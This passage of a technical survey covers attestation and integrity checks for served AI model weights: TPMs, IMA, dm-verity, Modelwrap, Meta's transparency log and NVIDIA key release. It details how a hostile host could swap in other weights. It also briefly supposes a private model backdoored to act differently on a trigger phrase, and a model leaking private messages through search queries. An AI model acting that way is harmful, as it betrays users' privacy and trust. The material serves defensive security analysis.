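Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full Trust Alchemist* that virtual TPMs typically run outside the VM, under the control of the hypervisor or system firmware. A hostile host could then give such a TPM any register values it liked. To prevent this, the TPM can run inside the VM's encrypted memory but out of reach of the VM's operating system. SEV-SNP supports this arrangement by dividing a VM into four privilege levels. The most privileged level can hold a small program called the Secure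 VM Service Module (SVSM), which contains the virtual TPM, while Linux runs at a lower level. According to Galanou and colleagues, this requires substantial changes to the VM's software and is hard to combine with standard cloud offerings.

The history in a TPM is also reliable only if nobody can reset the TPM separately from the machine. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks in which researchers reset certain TPMs while the computer kept running, then replayed acceptable measurements into the empty registers. In the example above, such an attack would let the operator return from *R*₃ to *R*₁ without breaking the hash function.

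Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines that run alongside a customer's ordinary cloud server. Software in an enclave can extend a register and then lock it, which prevents further extension for as long as the enclave runs. This suits a server that loads one model and never changes it. The loader records A and locks the register, and every later report contains the same value. But if the loader can still load B, it can do so without changing the locked value.

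| Platform | Measured at launch | Registers for later events |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | MRTD | Four, in the signed quote |
| Arm CCA | Realm Initial Measurement | Realm Extensible Measurements |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Launch digest | None; a virtual TPM can supply them |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Enclave image | Registers that software can extend and then lock |

Intel has four runtime measurement registers and a TPM has 24 registers, so several TPM registers correspond to one on Intel. In Cheng and colleagues' mapping, RTMR2 records the events that a TPM would spread over registers 8 to 15. If one program adds unpredictable events to RTMR2, the verifier can no longer compare the register with a fixed expected value and has to replay the whole log. Even predictable registers change with routine updates, so a harmless boot loader change can make a verifier reject a sound machine.

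### Hashing files on access

An operator can have the kernel record every relevant file instead of relying on each loader to record its own loads. Linux has included a subsystem for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), since version 2.6.30. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes the design it follows, which was developed at IBM. When a program opens or runs a file that IMA's policy covers, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register, normally number 10. IMA can also compare the hash with a stored reference value and refuse access if they differ.

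The IMA policy selects files by properties such as type, path, owner and the operation requested. For a model server, it would have to include the weight files, which are data and not programs. IMA would then record each model that the engine opened from a file, without any change to the engine. It would miss weights that the engine received over the network and placed directly in memory, because the engine would not access a file.

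IMA can produce hundreds of entries, too many for the memory reserved for the platform's main log, so the kernel provides them in a separate file. Lacko and Švenda advise verifiers to request that file along with the signed registers, or to work out a set of acceptable values beforehand.

Bohling, Mueller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* that IMA can itself be a target. One difficulty on a model server is that IMA does not hash a file again when the kernel rereads parts of it from disk. The kernel hashes the file on the first read and keeps a copy in memory, but if memory runs short, it may discard parts of that copy and read them from disk again. Weight files are large enough to make such a second read plausible, and the host could use it to swap in parts of B.

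IMA also depends on the kernel it runs in. In *PDRIMA*, Mao and Chang (2025) survey extensions that add functions such as container support and dynamic measurement. They conclude that these extensions still rely on a correct kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can undermine them.

PS-UIE, the AMD design that hashes whole log records, measures code from outside Linux, using a monitor that runs in the SVSM at the VM's most privileged level. Before Linux makes part of a program or library file executable, a kernel hook requests a decision from the monitor. The monitor reads the memory itself, hashes it, checks the hash against a signed policy, records the event in its own log and extends register 16 of the virtual TPM. Linux only passes the log on to the verifier, so it cannot alter past entries without causing a mismatch.

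The slowdown grows with the amount of code to hash. With measurement alone, starting a 4 KB program took 1.08 times as long as on an unmodified system, and starting a 1 MB program took 8.5 times as long. Mapping 16 shared libraries with enforcement switched on took about 2.5 times as long, or 1.3 times with a filter that rejects unknown files early.

The design improves on IMA because a compromised kernel cannot forge the monitor's measurements or rewrite its log. But Mao and Chang assume that the hooks in Linux faithfully report each event. A compromised kernel could skip the call and make the code executable anyway, and the induction would fail. The monitor also covers only executable files. Weights never become executable, so PS-UIE could confirm that the right inference engine was running without recording which model it had loaded. Extending it to weights would require another hook,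 and the monitor would have to hash hundreds of gigabytes.

### Recording what a policy selects

IMA applies one policy to the whole system and produces one list. Galanou and colleagues argue that this works poorly in a shared VM, because each tenant's verifier sees the other tenants' activity and must sort through irrelevant events. Their system, also for SEV-SNP, lets each verifier request evidence about a particular workload.

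The system uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, together with the hooks that Linux provides for security modules. The recording software sits on a read-only main file system, whose hash is in the measured kernel command line. A component called the recorder then collects three kinds of evidence on request:

- hashes of files or directories, combined into a single root hash
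- the policies that users have submitted for their workloads
- the commands that the system has carried out, such as configuration steps and changes to access rights

For software builds, another eBPF program detects commands that fetch source code and records the repository's address and the exact version. A separate component, the reporter, signs the workload's evidence with a key whose public half is in the hardware-signed report.

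The runtime overhead is small. Preparing a report on one workload took about 12 milliseconds, including 5 for the hardware report. Checking a 2.6 GB main file system at boot took 2.6 seconds. Galanou and colleagues also compared the eBPF source-code tracker with IMA on build jobs. IMA slowed Linux kernel builds by about 5% when one job ran alone and by 62% when 64 ran at once, while the tracker's delay was negligible. This is partly because the tracker records far fewer events. A model server opens few files, so it would probably not suffer the slowdown IMA caused with many parallel jobs, but IMA would have to hash very large files. Galanou and colleagues left machine-learning workloads to future work, and the workload in their 12-millisecond test had only 12 files totalling 92 KB.

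Having this recorder hash a directory of weights also wouldn't establish which weights the engine is using, because the recorder hashes the files as they are when the request arrives. If the engine loaded B an hour ago and the operator has since put A's files back, the evidence contains A's hash. A policy that recorded each opening of a weight file would be closer to what the client needs.

Past entries are less protected in this system than they would be with a hardware register. eBPF programs stop other processes from writing to the logs, and the reporter signs whatever the logs contain when a verifier requests a report. If an intruder takes over the kernel after B has loaded, they can delete the entry for B before the next report. With an RTMR, or a TPM in the SVSM, the entry's hash would already be in the register, so the verifier could detect the deletion.

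### Freezing the register: dstack on Kubernetes

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use runtime registers in nearly the opposite way in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, starts containers in groups called pods. Their platform, dstack-capsule, runs many pods in one TDX VM and gives each pod its own evidence.

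Yang and colleagues record only the platform in RTMR3, including the configuration of the agent that manages the VM, the machine's identifier and the agent's public key. They don't extend the register whenever a pod starts, because pods come and go constantly. The register would keep changing, the log would grow without limit, and a verifier checking one pod would need the history of all of them. After the privileged system components have started, the cluster's controller triggers what they call a privilege fuse. The agent then stops adding entries to RTMR3 and rejects new pods that request privileged access. A marker file keeps the VM in this state even after a restart.

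The fuse is implemented in software because TDX has no operation for locking a runtime register. RTMR3 keeps its value because the measured agent stops extending it. If other software in the VM extended the register later, the value would change, and a verifier expecting the frozen value would notice.

The identity of a pod goes into the report's 64-byte free field instead. When a pod requests a report, the agent asks the kernel which process is calling, which prevents one pod from posing as another. It then computes

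SHA-256( caller's data, pod identifier, hash of pod specification, workload identifier )

and has the hardware sign the result along with the registers. The specification covers the container images, commands, environment variables, storage volumes and resource limits. In a test, Yang and colleagues started 20 pods after the fuse, and RTMR3 did not change by a single byte.

Sharing a VM between pods saves memory. The platform used 793 MB, and each additional idle pod added about 2 MB, while Confidential Containers, an existing system that gives every pod its own VM, used about 2,075 MB per pod. Pods started in 6.25 seconds, compared with 8.85 seconds for Confidential Containers. Producing a report took about 24 milliseconds. However, all the pods depend on one kernel and one agent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a break-in could spread further than with separate VMs, and they add isolation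 between pods to limit this.

Whether a client can verify the model from the pod's evidence depends on where the weights are stored. If they are part of a container image that the specification identifies by its hash, the evidence covers them. If the pod reads them from a storage volume, the specification names the volume but does not commit to its contents, so the engine can load B without changing RTMR3 or the specification's hash.

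The design also keeps no history of pods in the register. Suppose the operator runs a pod that serves A, replaces it with one that serves B, and then starts A's pod again. RTMR3 has the same value throughout, and the current report identifies A's pod. A client who needs to know what the server ran last week would want an entry for B. For a client who only wants to know which pod is at the other end of the connection, dstack-capsule may be the better choice. The caller's data can include the connection's key, and the client does not have to replay the arrival of every other pod.

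## Fixing the weights before boot and checking every read

An event log lets a client detect that a server loaded model B, but it doesn't stop B from loading. If the operator knows before boot which model the server will run, the launch measurement can rule B out. The measurement only has to cover a hash of model A's weights and the code that compares incoming data with that hash. The weights can stay on the host's disk.

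A measured hash has no effect unless code in the VM compares the data with it, and if only that code is measured, the host can give the code the hash of B. When both the hash and the code are measured, the two VMs from the earlier example have different launch measurements.

### Checking one block at a time

An inference engine reads a weight file in pieces, but if the file has only a single hash over all its contents, software can't verify one piece without hashing them all. A Merkle tree, or hash tree, lets software check each piece separately. To build one, software splits the data into blocks and hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats the grouping until a single root hash remains.

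The Linux feature dm-verity uses such a tree to check disk reads. Android has protected phones' system partitions this way since 2013, as Tinfoil notes in explaining its own use of dm-verity for model weights. Tinfoil's example is a model with 140 GB of weights. With 4 KB blocks (4,096 bytes) and 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, the numbers are:

140,000,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 34.2 million data blocks

4,096 / 32 = 128 hashes per tree block

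Each level of the tree therefore has 1/128 as many blocks as the level below it, rounded up.

| Level | Contents | 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the single block at level 4. The whole tree takes up 269,134 blocks, or about 1.1 GB, adding 0.79% to the size of the weights. This share is nearly the same for every model, because 1/128 + 1/128² + … = 1/127. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% in its benchmarks. Four levels can cover 128⁴ blocks, or about 1.1 TB of weights, so the 554 GB Kimi K2 also needs four. A tree that grouped hashes in pairs would need 26 levels for the 140 GB model.

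When vLLM reads a block of weights, the kernel fetches the block, hashes it and compares the result with that block's entry in level 1. That entry also comes from the host's disk, so the kernel hashes the tree block that contains it and compares the result with an entry in level 2. It continues up to the top block, whose hash it compares with the root hash held in the VM's protected memory. A single read can require hashing five blocks. When vLLM reads blocks in order, the average is much closer to one, because 128 neighbouring data blocks share a level 1 block and the kernel can keep tree blocks in memory.

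To pass off a block of B as part of A, the host would have to change that block's hash in the tree and every hash above it, including the root hash, which it cannot change. Otherwise it would need a different block with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Swapping two genuine blocks also fails, because each position has its own hash.

When a check fails, the kernel normally returns a read error and the engine never receives the data. Some settings weaken this protection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, with *ignore_corruption* the kernel logs a bad block but lets the read go ahead. With *check_at_most_once*, the kernel verifies each data block only the first time it reads it from the disk, which detects changes made while the system was off but not changes made while it is running. A hostile host can change the disk at any time,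 so a verifier must confirm that the measured software uses neither setting.

### Putting the root hash in the launch measurement

dm-verity accepts whatever root hash it receives when the disk is opened, so the hash has to come from a measured source. *SNPGuard* (Wilke and Scopelliti, 2024), a set of open-source tools for SEV-SNP, passes it as a kernel parameter. Measured direct boot covers the kernel command line, so the launch measurement commits to every block of the disk. SNPGuard protects the VM's main file system this way, and a failed check halts the kernel. The method requires control over the VM's firmware and boot parameters, which the large public clouds did not fully offer at the time.

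On Intel TDX, the verifier also has to compare the runtime register that covers the command line with its expected value, or the host could boot the same firmware with a different root hash.

Chen, Dethise and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning*, use HOSTDATA, a field of AMD's report separate from the launch digest. Their system trains models jointly for several organisations and protects its container images with dm-verity. A policy file lists the expected root hashes, and HOSTDATA contains the hash of that policy. An agent in the measured initial RAM disk installs a policy only if its hash matches HOSTDATA. The operator can therefore reuse one initial RAM disk for many container images. If weights were protected this way, changing the model would change HOSTDATA but not the launch digest, so a verifier would have to check both.

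### Modelwrap, from download to load

Tinfoil's tool for model weights is called Modelwrap. It treats them much like an operating system image, since both are large and neither changes in use. The process has six steps:

1. **Download.** The operator names a model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and a specific commit (a fixed version of its files). Modelwrap downloads the files and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums.
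2. **Build the image.** Modelwrap packs the files into a read-only disk image in EROFS, a Linux file system format.
3. **Build the tree.** It computes the hash tree over the image and appends it. The root hash is the public commitment to the model.
4. **Commit.** The operator puts the root hash in a configuration file and the SHA-256 hash of that file on the VM's kernel command line.
5. **Boot.** Software in the VM compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line, then mounts the model image read-only through dm-verity, using the root hash in the file.
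6. **Load.** vLLM opens the weight files as usual, and the kernel checks every block it reads from the disk. vLLM needs no changes.

In the version Tinfoil described in February 2026, the root hash was directly on the command line, while its current documentation describes the longer chain through the configuration file. A client who sees only the launch measurement now needs that file to identify the model the measurement commits to. The longer chain also makes the measurement cover more than the weights. Genuine weights could still be served at lower precision or with a shorter context window, but the configuration file contains the command that starts vLLM, so setting either option there would change the file's hash.

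Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives an example configuration for Gemma 4 31B. The model's entry consists of the root hash, the size of the image in bytes (62,578,683,904) and an identifier. The hash tree begins just after the image. The vLLM command contains a directory path ending in the root hash and, separately, a name under which to offer the model. The operator can choose any name, so a client has to compare the root hash.

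For a public model, anyone can rebuild the image and compare root hashes. This works only if the same files always produce the same image, byte for byte. Different versions of a packing tool could arrange the files differently, so Modelwrap runs in a container image with fixed versions of its tools. It also numbers its file layouts, and the configuration can record which layout the operator used. That number and the Hugging Face commit together fully determine the root hash.

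Version 0.2.1, released in July 2026, also removed a dependence on unverified data. A dm-verity disk usually has a header with settings such as the block size and the salt, a value that dm-verity adds to each block before hashing it. The program that opens the disk, not the kernel, normally reads this header, and the host can change it. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) ignores the header and instead fixes the algorithm and block size in code, derives the salt from the model's name and commit, and takes the size from the measured configuration.

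An owner who keeps a model private can build the image from their own files and also encrypt it. Users can then confirm they are getting the same model every time, but they cannot rebuild the image to find out what it contains. Software in the VM decrypts the image, and dm-verity then checks the decrypted data. If the key's owner encrypted B under the same key, B would decrypt correctly but fail the root hash check.

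### What the checks cost

Tinfoil packaged three models to measure the build time, which the operator pays once per model version.

| Model | Size | Build time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

The loading delay from dm-verity recurs at each start. Tinfoil measured the worst case, in which every block has to be read from disk because nothing is in memory yet. On fast solid-state storage, reading all the model files took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it. The percentage slowdown should be smaller on slower disks, where the processor has more time to hash each block before the next one arrives. Once the weights are on the GPU, dm-verity does not slow responses to prompts.

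Newer kernels reduce the time that checking adds to loading. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity*, changed the code to hash two data blocks at once, which nearly doubles hashing speed on some processors. Uncached disk reads became roughly 35% faster overall, though he warns that this figure is hard to measure because it varies so much between runs. Tinfoil says that Linux 6.19 includes this kind of improvement, which it plans to adopt. If the full gain applied to weight files, the load in the example would take about 1 minute 20 seconds, a third longer than without checks.

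### Weights in the VM image, or a signature checked once

An operator could instead put the weights in the VM image with the operating system. If dm-verity protects the whole image, the security is the same, because one root hash covers what two would otherwise cover. Tinfoil keeps one image for the software that all its servers share and attaches a separate disk for each model because this is easier to maintain.

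Chen and colleagues decided against keeping their container images in the VM's memory because that uses a lot of memory and makes every VM download the image again at each boot. They leave the images on the host and use dm-verity to check them. The reasons for doing this are even stronger with a model of several hundred gigabytes.

Alternatively, the model's publisher can sign the files, and the server can check the signature after downloading them. Google (2025) backed a model-signing release in April 2025, pointing out that nobody can inspect a model's weights to see whether an attacker has altered them. Unlike a root hash, a signature is evidence of who published the files. It is weaker evidence of which model they contain, because a publisher's signature on last year's model stays valid and an operator could serve that model instead.

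Tinfoil's main objection is that a signature check protects the files only at the moment of checking. If the host controls the disk, it can replace the files as soon as the check succeeds. This matters in a confidential VM, though it may not matter much on an ordinary server whose owner trusts the disk.

### One full hash, and the second read

The server can also hash all the weights once at start-up and either compare the result with an expected value or report it to clients. Unlike a dm-verity root hash, the hash of an ordinary file does not depend on how a tool packs a disk image, so a client can compare it directly with the publisher's checksum.

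However, hashing the weights at start-up is slow for large models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports times of 58 to 65 seconds for models with seven to nine billion parameters. If each parameter takes two bytes, the largest of them is about 18 GB, so the hashing speed is a little under 0.3 GB per second. At that rate, 140 GB would take about eight minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* likewise reports that hashing on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 GB and more than ten minutes for models near 1 TB.

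This is partly because an ordinary SHA-256 hash over a file has to process the data in order. The data blocks in a hash tree don't depend on each other, so a processor can hash several at once. dm-verity also hashes each block as the engine loads it, which avoids a separate pass over the disk.

The more serious problem arises if the server hashes the file and then reads it again to load it. The PyTorch loader printed in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* does this, even though the paper aims to close the gap between check and use. One function opens the model file and hashes its contents, and then the loader opens the same path again to load the model. If the host controls the disk, it can return one file for the hash and a different one for the load.

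The host can tell when to switch because every block request goes through its virtual disk, so it can see the first pass over the file finish and the second begin. Let *D*(*i*, *t*) be what the disk returns when the VM reads block *i* at time *t*. The loader has established that the blocks *D*(*i*, *t*₁) hash to *h*, but the engine uses *D*(*i*, *t*₂), and nothing guarantees that the two are equal.

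The attack would sometimes fail because Linux still has the file in memory and uses that copy for the second read. But the kernel may discard such copies, as with IMA, and a model larger than the VM's free memory can't stay there in full. The safety of the load would then depend on how much memory was free, which no attestation report records.

With dm-verity, the kernel checks *D*(*i*, *t*₂) itself. It compares each block with the hash tree whenever it reads that block from the disk, so the check works however many times the engine opens the file and whatever the disk returned before. The other sound approach is to load from the same bytes that the software hashed, without reopening the file, as the loader in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) does. Hashing a whole file this way requires enough protected memory to hold it, whereas dm-verity needs to hold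 only the current data block and a few tree blocks.

### What the disk check leaves open

Tinfoil acknowledges that dm-verity no longer checks the weights once they are in GPU memory. If an intruder overwrites part of the model there, the disk still matches its root hash. The check therefore supports the third of the five premises, that the software loads only committed weights, but not the fourth, that nothing changes them afterwards.

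*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, next to where the model runs, and repeating the check while the server operates. According to the paper, this should reduce the time to check 100 GB from minutes to seconds. But the paper lists hardware attestation of the result and protection of the check against tampering as dependent on future hardware support. Until that support exists, a client has to trust the software that starts the check and reports its result.

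dm-verity also protects only the disk it is set up for. An engine can get weights in other ways:

- **From the network.** If vLLM receives the name of a Hugging Face model instead of a local path, it downloads the files itself.
- **From a temporary directory.** Tinfoil's example configuration gives the engine two writable directories in memory, of 512 MB and 2 GB. They are too small for the 62.6 GB model in the same file but could hold an adapter.
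- **Through an update interface.** Some engines accept new weights while running and write them directly to the GPU.

None of these involves a read from the protected disk, so all of dm-verity's checks would still succeed. The guarantee therefore requires measured software that prevents them. The measured configuration helps by fixing the path that vLLM loads from at start-up and listing the requests that outside clients can make. In the example, clients can request chat completions, a list of models and a health check.

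Tinfoil also offers writable disks that persist between boots, and the measurement does not cover them. Software in the VM encrypts these disks and detects altered data, but the host can restore an older copy of the whole disk or of individual sectors. If a customer kept weights there and replaced a faulty model with a corrected one, the host could restore the faulty one without causing an error. A fixed root hash prevents this because the older version has a different hash.

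A fixed root hash also means that every change of model requires a new launch measurement and a restart. One dm-verity option could avoid this by making the kernel require a signature on the root hash when software opens a disk, and check it against keys built into the kernel. A running VM could then open a disk created after it booted. The launch measurement would identify whose signatures the VM accepts, but not which model it runs.

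## Allowing later loads only of approved models

A fixed root hash ties a server to one model, so an operator who changes models often may prefer to measure a rule for approving models instead. The launch measurement then covers a loader and the conditions that weights must meet. The loader accepts any model that meets those conditions, including one trained after the operator built the image.

The client learns less this way. Write *W* for the loaded weights, *h* for the hash of A, and *S* for the set of approved hashes. With the fixed server, the client can conclude that

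hash(*W*) = *h*

With a rule, the client can conclude only that

hash(*W*) ∈ *S*

If models A and B are both approved, a VM running A has the same launch measurement as a VM running B, just as with the generic loader. Unlike the generic loader, neither VM will load an unapproved model. To know which approved model is running, a client also needs the hash of the weights that the loader accepted.

### Listed hashes, signatures and logs

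A loader can recognise an approved model by a listed hash, a publisher's signature or an entry in a transparency log. The methods differ mainly in who can add a model to the approved set *S* and who finds out when one is added.

The loader can compare the hash of the weights with a list of approved hashes. If the launch measurement covers the list, a verifier with a copy of the list knows every model the server can load, and adding a model changes the measurement. If the list is kept elsewhere, its maintainer can add a model without changing the measurement, so the verifier has to trust the maintainer. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* uses an outside list for whole VM images. Someone has to register an image's SHA-256 hash with a separate service before a VM running that image can receive production keys.

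**Publisher's signature.** The measured software contains a public key and accepts any weights signed with the matching private key. The verifier learns who approved the weights but cannot list the members of the approved set *S*, which grows with each new signature. The publisher could sign a special model for one customer without anyone else knowing. For containers on Kubernetes, NVIDIA specifies images signed with cosign, a common signing tool.

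Before loading a model, the loader can require proof that a transparency log contains the model's hash. The publisher can still approve any model, but doing so leaves a record that others can find. The log is usually a Merkle tree with one entry per approved item, and the proof is the set of hashes needed to recompute the root from the model's entry. The verifier compares the recomputed root with the one the log's operator has published. For a log with a million entries, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

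### Meta's package loader

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp approves later loads through a log. A user's phone sends its request to a confidential VM called the orchestrator, which passes it to other confidential VMs that run the models. The base image of these VMs contains no application. Software in the measured file system, the package loader, brings in the rest during start-up:

1. The host puts each package in a shared folder, along with a manifest and a proof from the log.
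2. The package loader copies the package into the VM and hashes it.
3. It compares the hash with the manifest, which lists package names, versions and expected hashes, and checks the proof.
4. If both checks succeed, the VM uses the package.

Meta gives this order, with copying first, for application containers. It prevents a swap before loading, since the host controls the shared folder.

How much the launch measurement fixes depends on where the manifest comes from. Meta's white paper describes a manifest inside the measured file system and also one that the host supplies with the package. A hash in the measured manifest ties the VM to one package as firmly as a root hash on the kernel command line does. A manifest from the host gives no assurance by itself, because the host could write B's hash in it, so security then depends on the log's proof. According to the white paper, different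 versions of a container can run on the same base image, so security must depend on the proof for at least some packages.

Models are only one of the things that need a proof. Each kind of artifact, Meta's word for anything security-relevant that the system loads, has its own namespace in the log. These are the ones that bear most directly on a model's answers:

| Namespace | Contents |
|---|---|
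| *prod.pc.predictor.cvm* | Base image of the VMs that run models |
| *prod.pc.predictor.container* | Container with the inference engine |
| *prod.pc.predictor.llm* | Language model |
| *prod.pc.predictor.cache* | Runtime kernel cache |
| *prod.pc.orchestrator.prompt* | System prompts |

A new system prompt can change every answer while the weights stay the same. The cache probably holds compiled GPU programs so that the engine doesn't have to build them at each start. If so, a malicious cache could make the GPU run a different computation on the genuine weights, and a proof for the weights alone would not reveal this.

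The namespaces stop the host from passing off an approved artifact of one kind as another. But the service uses several language models, and the list puts them all in one namespace. The namespace therefore shows that a model is approved for the service, but identifying the model requires its hash.

### A bundle for each session

When a client opens a session, an attestation agent in the VM generates a new key pair and assembles an attestation bundle. The bundle contains the client's nonce, the processor's certificates, the current list of withdrawn artifacts, and the log's proofs for the VM image and everything loaded into it. The agent puts hashes of the public key and the bundle into the attestation report's free field. The host can't take a bundle from a VM running B and replace B's proof with A's, because the bundle would no longer match the signed report.

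Each session gets a new bundle, but the model was checked at start-up. A new bundle is evidence about the current model only because Meta's software doesn't allow the packages to change while the VM runs.

The phone checks the orchestrator rather than the model itself. The orchestrator then checks the VMs that run the models, using a policy that specifies which artifacts each VM must prove and in which namespaces. The phone relies on the measured orchestrator to do this correctly. Users can turn on transparency reports, which are off by default and include attestation information for every VM that processed their data.

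### What the log's signature proves

To approve a model, Meta archives it and sends its hash to Cloudflare, which currently runs the log. Cloudflare adds the hash to the log and returns a signature with a timestamp and a serial number called an epoch. Meta stores this signature with the model as the proof.

When Meta announced the system in April 2025, it described a third-party ledger. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), NCC Group's review of the system for Meta, objects to the term "inclusion proof" because it normally means that the verifier recomputes the root of a Merkle tree, whereas here the client only checks a signature. A footnote in the October 2026 white paper now describes the log as a simple one maintained by a third party.

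So the client has to trust Cloudflare that the hash is in the log. If Cloudflare signed a hash without publishing it, the client's check would still succeed. An auditor might notice, because each signature's epoch is one higher than the last. The transparency reports contain the epoch of each proof, and Cloudflare's *Epochs* documents an interface for querying the log by namespace and epoch, but someone has to compare the reports with the log. If a user's report shows epoch 5,012 and the log has a different hash there, or none, the user has evidence that something is wrong.

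Bakos Lang and colleagues also point out that Cloudflare has a contract with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so its main reason not to collude is the risk to its reputation. They recommend that Meta tightly restrict who can submit artifacts for signature.

Cloudflare's signature shows that Cloudflare recorded a hash, not that anyone examined the model. If Meta decided to replace A with the cheaper B, it could log B's hash and serve B the same day, and every check would succeed. The scheme protects much better against a rogue administrator or an intruder on the host, who cannot get a new model signed. Against Meta itself, the scheme mainly ensures that a change of model leaves a public record.

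### How long a withdrawn model stays acceptable

An approval in Meta's system expires after a period set for its namespace. For models, which Meta updates irregularly, this period is on the order of months. Meta can withdraw an artifact earlier by adding it to a revocation list, which covers all namespaces and also needs Cloudflare's signature. Meta publishes the list every three hours, and each signature on it expires after 24 hours. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security audit done before launch, found that the system lacked both expiry and enforced namespaces.

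A verifier accepts a model at time *t* only if all of these conditions hold:

- *t* − (time of the model's signature) ≤ the limit for its namespace
- *t* − (time of the list's signature) ≤ 24 hours
- the model is not on the list

The host delivers the list that the server presents. A hostile host can therefore withhold a new list so that the server keeps presenting an old one until its signature expires.

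Suppose Cloudflare signs a list at 09:00 and Meta withdraws model A at 09:05. The next list, at 12:00, includes A. If the host withholds it, clients keep accepting the 09:00 list, and with it model A, until 09:00 the next day. That is 23 hours and 55 minutes after the withdrawal. If Meta had withdrawn A at 11:55, the old list would have had just over 21 hours left. In general, let *r* be the time of the withdrawal and *s* the time of the last signature on a list without A. The next list comes three hours after *s*, so

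*r* − 3 h < *s* ≤ *r*

and the old list expires at *s* + 24 h, which is between 21 and 24 hours after the withdrawal. If Meta misses a publication, for example because it needs time to confirm the problem, each missed list adds three hours. Clients make these checks when a session opens, so a session that starts just before the deadline can also run past it.

The delay could be nearly as long even without an attack. The white paper also states that the VMs refresh their revocation lists daily, so an honest server might hold the 09:00 list for most of a day. If VMs fetched each list as it appeared, the delay would be about three hours.

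The time limits also require a clock that the host can't turn back. AMD's Secure TSC feature gives the VM a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor can't influence, and the VM sets it from an authenticated time server at boot. The phone sends its own time with each request. When the orchestrator checks the VMs that run the models, it uses the later of the two times, so delaying one clock does not revive an expired approval.

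A server without a valid list fails the check, so the host can delay a withdrawal but not block it indefinitely. But if Cloudflare went more than a day without being able to sign a list, clients would refuse every server, including those running sound models.

A model that Meta replaces but doesn't withdraw stays acceptable for much longer. If approvals lasted six months and Meta released a new model every two months, three models would be acceptable at any time. A server could run the oldest of them and pass every check. A client would notice only if it compared the model's hash with the newest one in the log.

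### When the model is private

Researchers can obtain the binaries that Meta logs, but Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. For these, outsiders see only a hash.

The hash is still useful because two users who find the same hash in their evidence know they were served the same weights, and if it changes, they know the model changed. This makes it hard to secretly give one person an altered model. But outsiders can't tell from the hash what the weights do. Meta could log a quantized model, or one trained to behave differently when the input contains a certain phrase, without their knowing.

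Outsiders can compute the hash of an open model themselves. In the version that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose weights are public, wrote the summaries, and a private Meta model checked them. If Meta published how it packages the weights, anyone could confirm Llama's hash, but not the private model's.

To limit the damage a private model could do, Meta loads models only in a format that holds weights and no executable code, so a malicious model cannot take over the VM just by being loaded. Its output can still affect privacy. When a request needs current information, a model in the VM writes a web search query, which leaves the VM in plain text. Meta allows up to five queries per prompt, each of at most 100 characters, so a model that copied private messages into its queries could leak up to 500 characters per prompt. Users can see the queries and turn web search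 off, but the model's hash doesn't show whether it behaves this way.

Someone has to examine the weights to find out. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that third parties can access the private artifacts under a non-disclosure agreement, and they call for a precise framework for repeated reviews. They also suggest depositing the artifacts with an outside party. In a later dispute, that party could hash its copy, compare the result with the log, and prove which weights the VM had been running.

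### Releasing keys only to approved machines

With key release, approval applies to the machine instead of the model. Only a VM with approved measurements receives the key to the encrypted weights.

NVIDIA has a reference architecture for this, last updated in June 2026. It is meant for companies that want to run a proprietary model on their own machines without the model's provider losing control of the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process:

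1. The provider builds the VM image, encrypts the weights, and gives the key to a key-management service along with a policy for releasing it.
2. The operator starts a VM from the provider's image.
3. Software in the VM collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and the VM's own software, bound to a nonce from the verifier.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy.
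5. A key broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, and sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
6. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference engine starts taking requests.

According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the measurements cover the boot chain, the inference engine and any configuration relevant to the policy. The encrypted weights can be part of the image, but the VM can also mount them from storage or download them after boot.

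If the software is sound, this process guarantees that

a VM can read A ⇒ the VM had approved measurements when it received the key

A client who wants to know which model is answering needs a different implication:

a VM has approved measurements ⇒ the VM is running A

Releasing A's key only to an approved VM keeps A secret but does not ensure that A answers the prompts. Suppose the approved image contains a loader that opens any model it finds on the attached disk, decrypting it if necessary. The VM requests A's key, receives it and serves A. Later, the operator attaches a disk with B, a small open model in unencrypted files, and has the engine load it. B needs no key, so the key broker receives no request that it could refuse. B now answers the prompts, although A's weights are still hidden from the host, the VM's launch measurement is unchanged, and the broker's records correctly show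 that A's key went to an approved machine. The operator could even start a second VM from the same image with only B attached, and it would have the approved measurements without ever having contacted the broker.

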